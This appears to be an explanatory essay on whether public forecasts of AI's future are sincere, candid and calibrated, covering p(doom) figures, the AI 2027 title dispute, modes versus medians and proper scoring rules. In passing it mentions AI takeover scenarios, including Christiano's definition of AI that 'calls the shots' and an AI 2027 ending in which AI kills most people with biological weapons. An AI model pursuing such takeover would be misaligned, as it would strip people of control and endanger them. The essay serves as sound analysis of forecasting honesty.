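# Honesty and calibration in public forecasts of AI's future

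## What does a public forecast of AI's future claim, and when is it honest?

Public forecasts of AI's future are statements about how capable artificial intelligence will become, how soon, and how it will affect people. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as people across almost all mental work, although forecasters set different thresholds. Others concern superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

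The people who make these forecasts have different jobs. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes timelines and long stories about how the coming years might go. Company heads give numbers in interviews. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*. Academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, also give numbers, as do safety researchers at the companies. Columnists and bloggers repeat the figures, argue about them and sometimes add their own.

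A forecaster who thinks a bad outcome is fairly likely can state the probability. They can also describe a future that goes well, in the hope that readers will work towards it, or soften the number or the words around it so that readers do not panic or stop listening. Whether the hopeful story or the softened number is honest depends on what the forecaster claims by publishing it.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) collected replies from colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), backed Coxon, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and putting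 the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and the debate spread from specialists to lawmakers and investors.

Two months later Paul Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He had helped invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. By his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems in a takeover pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

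The columnist Tim Harford doubts that such numbers help. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he asked what a sensible estimate would look like. Philip Tetlock, who studies expert prediction, made forecasts testable by tying them to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. That method is of little use for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check whether they came true. Harford also pointed out that people make predictions for small talk, attention and reputation as well as to guide decisions, and questioned whether "the ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. Hinton seems to partly agree. In a BBC interview, he called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

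### Four kinds of statement

Some of the trouble arises because audiences mistake one kind of statement for another. A **forecast** states how likely the speaker thinks something is to happen. Hubinger's figure is a forecast. So is the answer the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) got in *Paul Christiano* when he asked about the risk of a takeover in the next year: "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

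A **conditional forecast** gives the probability of an event on the supposition that something else happens, or that nothing changes. Christiano made one in Toronto. If companies build AI as fast as they can, he said, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". He does not expect them to go quite that fast. To get from a conditional forecast to a forecast, one has to weigh each condition by its own probability:

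P(takeover) = P(takeover if companies race) × P(they race) + P(takeover if they do not) × P(they do not)

Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI takeover is 50% likely if companies race and 10% likely otherwise, and puts the chance of a race at 25%. The overall forecast is then 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75, or 20%. Anyone who repeats the 50% without its condition is reporting two and a half times the forecaster's overall estimate.

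Dellinger (2026) reported in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* that in September Christiano gave a catastrophic loss of human control a 4% chance within one year and 15% within three. Christiano described these as subjective judgements. They were also "all-things-considered" estimates, meaning that they allowed for other people's opinions and for flaws in his own model. The 15% forecast is consistent with a 50% chance in an all-out race, provided that Christiano thinks such a race is no more than 30% likely.

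Christiano's podcast answer, "more like 10% than 1%", is a choice between two orders of magnitude, and 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% by ratio. He may well have grown more worried between September and November, but the phrase alone does not show that. Yet Constantin (2026) turned it into a single figure in the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

Reports can easily drop a forecast's conditions in the same way. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) kept the condition in its full headline. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, opened by describing the odds as a coin toss "over the next year or so", which shortened the three-year period and left the condition for a quotation further down. Wilkins also credited Christiano with a 20% estimate by Buck Shlegeris, head of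 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Dellinger's earlier article had attributed that estimate correctly.

A reader who met all these numbers in one week could easily take them for rival answers to one question. Set side by side, with the figures from an AI forecasting project that Harford cites, they look like this:

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
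| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | Above 10% |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of human control | One year; three years | None | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | One year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | Three years | Companies build as fast as they can | About 50% |
| Shlegeris | Misaligned AI ends normal life, by death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | None | Maybe 20% |
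| AI forecasters in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook | AI kills about a billion people | 2030; 2050 | None | Under 0.5%; under 5% |

The table shows some real disagreement, since Hubinger's figure is hard to reconcile with the AI forecasters' figures for 2030 and 2050 when killing everyone includes killing a billion. But Shlegeris and Hubinger could agree completely, because Shlegeris counts many outcomes short of extinction. Timelines are hard to compare for the same reason, as two people who name years five apart may have different events in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people may be counting down to, including the first system with a given ability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, visible takeover, and everyone's death. The AI Futures Project uses its own milestones, such as a "Superhuman AI Researcher" able to take over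 AI research.

A **scenario** is a detailed story of one possible future, which its authors may or may not present as likely. In one ending of the AI Futures Project's AI 2027, for example, an AI kills most people with biological weapons. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given the steps before it, the chance that the whole story happens is about 11%. A scenario can still show people something that a forecast cannot. Harford retells the planning expert Kees van der Heijden's account of meeting strategists at a mainframe computer company. They had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but had not considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even if their forecast was perfectly accurate, they would still have planned for the wrong business. Scenarios also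 carry the risk that readers will come to expect the story to happen. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a serious possibility, worries that some people now treat it as the baseline.

A **recommendation** states what people should do, without claiming that they will do it. Christiano, for example, told Patel that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. A recommendation can also take the form of a prescriptive scenario, a story that shows what its authors think should happen. AI 2040, a later work by the AI Futures Project, contains one, which the group recommends but thinks is unlikely.

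When people who build AI forecast its dangers, their forecasts can also be misread as threats. The title of Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* treats Hubinger's forecast this way. That misrepresents what Hubinger said, but the mistake is understandable. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't affect the storm, Hubinger works for a company with some control over the event, so the forecast is partly about what Anthropic and its competitors will do.

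### Sincerity, candour and calibration

People who call a forecast honest may be praising its sincerity, candour or calibration. A sincere forecaster reports what they believe. A candid one also volunteers the beliefs that matter to the audience. A calibrated forecaster's stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. Unlike sincerity, calibration can't be achieved by an effort of will, because it depends on how the world turns out.

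An example with four invented forecasters shows how much honesty and calibration can differ. All four publish a probability for each of the same 100 events in the coming year, such as a certain model shipping on time or a certain law passing. Seventy of the events happen.

- Ana believes that each event is 70% likely and publishes 70%. She is sincere and calibrated.
- Boris believes 95% and publishes 95%. He is just as sincere as Ana, and badly overconfident.
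- Carla also believes 95%, but publishes 70% because she does not want to look like a crank. Her published record is perfect, by luck: her softening happened to cancel out her overconfidence.
- Dan believes 70% and publishes 30% to keep people calm. He is insincere and wrong.

A reader who sees only the published numbers and the results cannot tell Ana from Carla. A good track record is therefore evidence of calibration but only weak evidence of sincerity. Carla's readers did better than Boris's, although Boris gave his honest opinion. But Carla's readers have less reason to rely on her next year, because her accuracy came from two mistakes that roughly cancelled out, and the mistakes may not cancel out again.

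We cannot check a 10% forecast of extinction by counting how often extinction happens in 100 cases. It is also not obvious what it would mean for a 10% forecast of a single event to be correct. *Guesswork* (Horowitz, 2026), a philosophical study of degrees of belief, calls it "somewhat mysterious" how such states can get things right or wrong. Scoring rules grade probabilities against results, so they cannot grade a forecast until there is a result. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook partly addresses this by also asking about smaller disasters, starting at a thousand deaths, which people can observe and which may be informative about larger ones. Beyond that, someone who hears a p(doom) has to rely on the speaker's reasons and sincerity.

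Sincerity alone is a weak protection, because a literally true statement can mislead. Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as the radio station Gaydio reported, and explained that his worry was superintelligence arising from AI that builds smarter versions of itself. A company spokesperson who shared Hubinger's whole view could publish only the remark about present models. The spokesperson would believe every word, but the public would wrongly conclude that the company's experts are not worried. Similarly, someone who shared Amodei's 25% estimate could sincerely tell an interviewer that AI will probably not end in disaster, and leave out the one-in-four chance that it will.

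Silence can mislead in the same way. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian legislators that human extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. Outsiders could take the silence of these researchers for a lack of concern, even though keeping quiet involved no lie.

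Candour is the harder standard to apply, because no one can volunteer everything and speakers have to judge what matters. A workable test is whether the speaker has left out a belief that they know would change the audience's conclusion. The spokesperson who mentions only present models fails this test, but a forecaster can leave out a technical doubt that would move the estimate from 12% to 11% and still pass.

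### What a prediction commits its speaker to

Many public forecasts, such as "AI will take over by 2030", don't state a probability. To judge whether someone is sincere in making such a forecast, we need to know what belief it expresses. Sincerity might require the speaker to know that the outcome will happen, to think it highly probable, or only to think it more likely than any other outcome.

Philosophers of language have studied this question through the norms of speech acts, the rules that speakers become answerable to when they assert, promise or predict something. In *Iffy predictions and proper expectations*, Benton and Turri (2014) rank speech acts by how much they commit the speaker. A guess needs no evidence, a prediction needs some, an assertion needs knowledge, and a guarantee needs the speaker to know that they know. Benton and Turri's rule is that a speaker may predict something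 if and only if they properly expect it, which means that they think it more likely than not (above 50%) and their evidence supports that.

Cariani, in *On Predicting*, accepted the general approach and argued that the wording matters. "I predict that she will win but I don't know that she will" is acceptable, but "She will win but I don't know that she will" is not. Similarly, someone with one ticket in a fair lottery may say "I predict that my ticket will not win", but may not flatly say "My ticket will not win", however long the odds. So the plain sentence is an assertion as well as a prediction, and purely statistical evidence does not entitle a speaker to assert it, even when the probability is very high. Context can relax this standard. Benton and Turri note that if someone asks who will win a close election, "Obama will win" passes as a mere prediction, because everyone understands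 that the speaker cannot know.

Cariani also thinks that the 50% threshold is too high for "I predict". A football fan can properly predict that Spain will win the World Cup without being willing to bet on Spain against all the other teams combined. Spain only has to be more likely to win than any other single team. Benton and Turri had anticipated this case in a footnote about a basketball tournament with more than 64 teams. They allow that picking the most likely team may be enough, but only where everyone involved understands that nobody could be more than 50% confident, and they are unsure whether to call the pick a prediction or a guess.

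That proviso matters a lot for AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks 2029 is the most likely year for AGI, with a probability of 15%. "I predict 2029" is proper under Cariani's rule but improper under Benton and Turri's main rule, because the forecaster thinks 2029 is 85% likely to be wrong. Sports fans know that the favourite in a large tournament usually loses. Newspaper readers have no such background knowledge about AGI dates, so a bare year that may be acceptable among specialists can be misleading in a headline. The title of AI 2027 raises the question of whether a bare year misleads its readers.

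Christiano's most widely repeated sentence has the same structure. He told the Toronto audience that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". This would be true of a listener with a 25% chance of dying from AI, 20% from heart disease, 20% from cancer and 35% from all other causes combined, even though that listener has a 75% chance of dying from something other than AI. Wells's subtitle for the report on the lecture, "AI will probably kill most of us", is a much stronger claim than anything in the passages Wells quotes.

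By either rule, a person with a p(doom) of 10% is not predicting doom. If they predict anything, it should be survival. Someone who says "There is a 10% chance" is making a claim about probability, which commits them to holding roughly that degree of belief and having some grounds for it. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, praised the protest group Stop AI's poster "AI WILL KILL US ALL" for making the point clearly. But a researcher who thinks the chance is 10% could not sincerely carry that poster, and on Cariani's account even someone who thinks it is 90% would be claiming too much.

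Cariani adds that a proper prediction needs a serious possibility that evidence will turn up to settle it, though that evidence need not be available both ways. "A city will never be built here" is a proper prediction because building a city there would refute it, even though no one will ever be able to confirm it. Similarly, no one would be left to confirm a prediction of extinction within a decade, but everyone alive in late 2036 will know if it was wrong. An undated prediction of doom can be neither confirmed nor refuted, because there is no date on which living people could establish that AI will never kill everyone. Harford's objection to swapping p(doom) figures is strongest against figures without a date, and Hubinger's figure had one.

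Conditional forecasts can also remain untested. In Cariani's example, "If Liz runs, she will win" is a fair prediction even if Liz doesn't run. Christiano's 50% estimate is conditional on companies building AI as fast as they can. If they slow down, as he hopes, no one will learn whether the estimate was good.

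## Which year or number should stand for an uncertain forecast?

Most forecasters spread their belief about when AGI will arrive over many years, but a title or a headline has room for only one. Suppose that an invented forecaster, Eva, holds these probabilities:

| Year | AGI arrives in that year | AGI has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 15% | 38% |
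| 2029 | 11% | 49% |
| 2030 | 8% | 57% |
| Later | 43%, thinly spread | |

Eva's mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. Her median, the year in which the running total of her probabilities passes 50%, is 2030. A reporter could truthfully write "AGI most likely to arrive in 2027", "AGI more likely than not by the end of 2030" or "Expert gives AGI in 2027 less than one chance in five". The first headline sounds alarming and the third reassuring, though all three describe the same forecast.

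The average gives another, less stable date. If Eva spreads the last 43% of her probability evenly over 2031 to 2070, her average is about 2038. If she spreads it out to 2100, the average moves to about 2044, even though her forecast for the years before 2031 is the same.

AGI timelines usually have this lopsided shape, because AGI can't arrive in the past but could be delayed for decades. In August 2026, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, published a forecast for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland gave a 10% chance of reaching this milestone by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The median is only two and a half years after the 10% date, but the 90% date is four decades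 after the median.

A small change in a forecast can shift the mode. If Eva moves two percentage points of probability from 2027 to 2028, her most likely year becomes 2028, though her median stays at 2030. The median is steadier, but it doesn't show how likely AGI is in the earlier years. A legislator who needs until the end of 2027 to pass a law wants to know that Eva sees a 23% chance of AGI by then, and can't learn that from her median.

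### Why the likeliest story is improbable

Forecasters who write a scenario have to choose many details besides the year. The story in the earlier example, with ten details that are each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance of coming true in full, but it can still be the most likely story available. If each detail could go one of two ways, there are 1,024 possible stories, and one that differs from the most likely story only in its last detail has a chance of under 3%. The most likely story is four times as likely as that one, but it will still probably be wrong in at least one detail. If it also needs AGI to arrive in 2027, which Eva considers 18% likely, its chance drops to about 2%.

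The story can still be useful. If the ten details are independent, a reader should expect about eight to come true, and there is an 88% chance that at least seven will. It makes more sense to ask how many details of a scenario came true than whether they all did.

Readers find this hard to keep in mind because detail makes a story easier to believe. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in 1983. In their best-known experiment, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. Most judged her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professionals made the same mistake. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that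 the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although its event was a special case of the first.

In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland described the same trade-off. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but Lifland thinks it is valuable to work through a future in detail and offer specific hypotheses, even if each one is unlikely. The team wanted AI 2027 to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be.

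Detailed stories also tend to place events too early. Suppose a project has five steps, and each takes one month with a probability of 60% and three months with a probability of 40%. A story that follows the more likely outcome at each step will finish the project in five months, but the chance that no step is delayed is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Both the most likely total and the median are nine months, with two steps delayed. One commenter defended AI 2027 with a similar argument, that a person may expect a project to take six months yet describe only four months of work when asked to list the steps, because the list leaves out unexpected delays.

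A computer model of AI progress can show the same gap. Running it once with every input set to its median may give quite a different date from the median of many runs with varied inputs. A single model can therefore produce three dates (the mode, the median and the result of a run with median inputs), and reporters mixed these up when they wrote about AI 2027.

### How AI 2027 got its year

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces his median date for AGI from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 later that year, and 2027 by December 2022. The median was still 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024 and when it had a full draft a year later. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic,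 about the gaps between doing well on tests and doing the real work.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and kept 2027 as the year. They called the scenario "our best guess" about the impact of superhuman AI and wrote that "Our goal is predictive accuracy". They also wrote that it depicted one of many possible futures, and they gave it two endings, the second more hopeful.

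Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote up the scenario, explained the year in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode "and because it would be annoying to change". The other members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about an 80% chance that things would go more slowly. Eva's forecast is almost the same, since she gives a 77% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

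Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. Lifland later recalled that most of the authors' modes were around 2027 or 2028, and told AXRP that the whole team thought the story's timing was at least close to the most likely. In April 2025, the year in the title, 2027, was the lead author's mode, about a year before that author's median and four years before Lifland's.

Both forecasters' medians moved later over the rest of 2025. On 22 November the team added a note to the scenario's front page "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that nobody knew exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". That same month Kokotajlo gave his current estimate as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

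In December the group released a new model of AI progress, and several newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their predicted date for catastrophe. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction with three complaints. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident of 2027. Several compared the old mode with a new median, or with a run of the new model that used median inputs. Several credited Kokotajlo with dates that the model's website had calculated from Lifland's inputs.

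These mistakes changed the size of the apparent delay. Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, or by about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Measuring from 2027 adds a year. The error is much larger for Lifland, whose median had moved three and a half years, from 2031 to January 2035, but seems to have moved seven and a half when measured from the year in the title. The newspapers were still right that the authors now expected AGI later. *Inc*'s headline made a more basic mistake by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of humanity in 2027. In the scenario, 2027 is the year when AI begins to improve itself very quickly, and Alexander's launch post gave 2030 as the earliest date for an AI attack on humans.

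The group called the comparison of mode with median "wrong, but tricky" and took some of the blame, because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

The forecasts then reversed direction in Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, with both forecasters moving their Automated Coder medians more than a year earlier. The main evidence was the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half as previously estimated. Impressed by the newest models, Kokotajlo also lowered the estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

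| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The milestone changes partway down the table, so the last rows do not continue the series in the first. The group defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work, a harder milestone than the coding one, which should come earlier. The group also clarified that its August forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

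The biggest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. In November they also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

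Their main reason was a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that AI 2027 had forecast for five months later. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, their own model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. They then projected the trend using several simple methods. Most put the Superhuman AI Researcher in the second half of 2027, and one put it in mid-2028. They published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusion.

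### Did the title mislead?

Critics objected to the year soon after publication. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, pointed out in a long 2025 critique that none of the authors had 2027 as their median. In titotal's view, the work spread so widely because it combined a compelling story with research that looked more rigorous than it was.

Much of the critique concerns one curve. The authors' model tracked how long a task AI could complete, starting at 15 minutes, and gave about 40% weight to the possibility that each doubling of that length would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

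4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, AI can do tasks of unlimited length in under four years, no matter how short the tasks it can do at the start. Another reader tested the simulation by cutting the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved only to 2035, and the most likely date was still in 2026. Because the forecast barely responds to how capable AI is today, it depends mostly on the choice of curve, and titotal found the reasons for that choice weak.

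Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and agreed to fix most of them, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. In July Lifland moved the median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. Lifland conceded to another critic that the group had not prominently stated that the forecast relied on debatable input choices. Lifland had hesitated to add a disclaimer because lay readers might dismiss the forecast as useless, and admitted that this concern could be motivated reasoning.

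Other critics cared more about the title. One asked why the authors had not set the story in 2029 or 2030, between Kokotajlo's median and Lifland's, and found the choice of the most likely year "a bit disingenuous". The critic worried that if 2027 passed quietly, the public would dismiss the authors as always wrong and miss their point. Another critic, interviewed by the team for advice early in the project, accused them of sacrificing credibility in 2027 for short-term attention.

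Lifland replied that a mode is a fair choice if it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. The story was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and rewriting a nearly finished draft to change the date by one year would have been a lot of work. Lifland also gave some weight to warning people that things could get extreme very soon, but did not recall the team choosing the year to help the story spread. In hindsight, Lifland thought it would have been reasonable to push for a date between the two authors' views.

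Kokotajlo's first choice of title had been "What 2027 Looks Like", after a 2021 blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", which had predicted several developments in AI well. In retrospect, Kokotajlo thought only one alternative, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. When readers later suggested renaming the scenario, Kokotajlo shared their worry about confusion but was reluctant, because the authors had stated their uncertainty from the beginning. The group instead planned to publish a second big scenario, set around 2032, to represent Lifland's median.

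The charge partly fails because the title was sincere: 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, and Alexander disclosed the later medians on the day of publication. But the critics are right that the title lacked candour. Many people would remember only the title, and most of them would take it to mean "we expect this in 2027". Kokotajlo thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive after 2027, and Lifland thought this much more likely than not. One sentence on the front page could have prevented the misunderstanding, but the authors took more than seven months to add it.

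The November 2026 update weakens the prediction that 2027 would pass quietly and embarrass everyone involved. But it is still a forecast, and most of its authors also wrote AI 2027, so it can't serve as an independent check on them. If a Superhuman AI Researcher does arrive in 2027, that will favour people who took the year seriously over people who dismissed it. Someone who gave the year 18% would have done nine times better than someone who gave it 2%, and the title AI 2027 would also have been closer than Lifland's median. If companies deliberately slow down, as the authors hope, the year may pass without testing the forecast.

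Whether the title misled people in April 2025 depends on what the authors believed and what readers understood at the time, not on which of these outcomes occurs. The update has a similar problem. Its subtitle is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". This time the authors do think that will probably happen if nobody slows down, but the subtitle leaves out the condition. A reader who sees only the subtitle could again mistake a conditional forecast for an unconditional one, and "After All" may suggest that the group had firmly predicted 2027 from the start.

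### One's own impression or everyone's?

Forecasters also have to choose between the impression they get from their own reasoning and an all-things-considered view, like Christiano's in September, that takes other people's opinions into account.

In April 2025 the two versions of the group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's all-things-considered median was 2030, to allow for missing factors and the chance that the whole framework was poor. Such adjustments can also make a date earlier. In January 2026 Lifland's dates were about a year and a half later than the model's for an Automated Coder, but about a year and a half earlier for AGI. Lifland thought the model underestimated the speed of progress after coding was automated, because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

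The best-known example of a forecaster giving two numbers is Geoffrey Hinton. In a question-and-answer session that METR published in June 2024, he said of the existential threat from AI, "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%." He added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he put the risk at "sort of 10 to 20%".

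Hinton's public figure has stayed close to that range. In an interview quoted by TechSpot, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will take over, and called it "just a wild guess". In the September 2026 BBC interview, he called a 10% chance of extinction "not unreasonable". *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that he also thought it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. He now thought a catastrophe could come within ten years or sooner, down from earlier estimates of 30 to 50 years and then 10 to 20. In October, *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) again gave his figure as 10% to 20%, this time for AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades.

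Hinton's number has hardly changed in two years, although he now thinks the danger is much closer. He has also used it for both AI takeover and human extinction, which are different events because an AI could take over without killing everyone. Readers who saw only the recent interviews would not learn that in 2024 his own reasoning pointed to a figure at least two and a half times as high.

The lower figure is honest if 10 to 20% is what Hinton believes after weighing everything, including other people's views. If many well-informed people look at the same evidence and see less danger, their disagreement is itself evidence, and a reasonable person should move towards them. But "I actually think" could also mean that Hinton still believed the higher number and kept quiet about it because others disagreed, which would be shading. The first reading is more natural because Hinton refers to everybody's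 opinions. A bet would help to show which reading is right. If the winner could collect, someone who really believes 55% should accept an even-money bet on catastrophe, and someone whose considered view is 15% should refuse it.

The adjustment is a large one. Suppose that Hinton's own impression was 55% and that the other people averaged 5%. To arrive at 15%, Hinton would have to give the private impression a weight of only one fifth:

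0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 5% = 15%

That may be too modest for someone who has spent a career on neural networks, or it may be about right because, as Hinton says, nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate.

The choice also affects anyone who combines several experts' numbers. Suppose that, among five equally well-informed experts, one has a private impression of 60% and the other four have 10%, so the average is 20%. If the worried expert reports 20%, after allowing for the others' views, while they report their own impressions, the published numbers average only 12%, because the four calmer opinions are counted twice. If all five adjust and report 20%, the average is right, but nobody can see that one of them was far more worried than the rest. Private impressions are therefore more useful in a survey, while someone asking a single trusted adviser what to do needs the all-things-considered number.

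Most interviewers don't say which number they want, and listeners can't tell which one the forecaster gave. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's 10 to 20% as "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. As Constantin reported, Hinton answered that he was warning of a serious risk rather than making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That argument works as well at 10% as at 50%, so the lower number is enough for Hinton's purpose. But the gap between the two could change a government's decision about how much economic growth to give up for safety.

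## How is calibration measured, and how well have AI forecasters done?

To check someone's calibration, group their finished forecasts by the probability they stated, then count how often the events in each group happened. For an invented forecaster with 200 finished forecasts, the result might look like this:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
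| 10% | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| 30% | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 90% | 50 | 38 | 76% |

If the forecaster were perfectly calibrated, the last column would match the first, apart from luck. Luck could explain most of these gaps. For example, someone whose 70% forecasts are well calibrated will still see 24 or fewer out of 40 come true about one time in nine. Luck is a less likely explanation for the bottom row. If events given a 90% chance really happened 90% of the time, 38 or fewer out of 50 would happen only about once in 300 tries, so this forecaster is overconfident when nearly sure.

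Such a table needs a lot of forecasts with known results, and most people who make public forecasts about AI have only a handful.

### Why honesty gets the best score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all their forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

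Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². Otherwise the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the forecaster's report doesn't affect it. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for reporting something other than the belief, and it is zero only when q equals p. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

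Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, someone who believes an event has a 20% chance would expect to score 0.32 by reporting 20% and 0.20 by reporting 0%. Because lower scores are better, this rule would reward people for calling every unlikely event impossible.

Suppose a forecaster believes 20% but publishes 5% to avoid frightening people. The expected Brier score is 0.15² + 0.16, or 0.1825, which is 14% worse than the 0.16 expected from publishing 20%. If the same forecaster believes 2% and publishes 0.5%, the published probability is again a quarter of the believed one, but the understatement adds only 0.015², or 0.000225, to an honest score of 0.0196.

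The logarithmic score, also proper, penalizes this more heavily. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so someone who said 0% gets an infinitely bad score if the event occurs.

| Belief | Report | Honest Brier score | Extra penalty | Honest log score | Extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.16 | 0.0225 | 0.500 | 0.140 |
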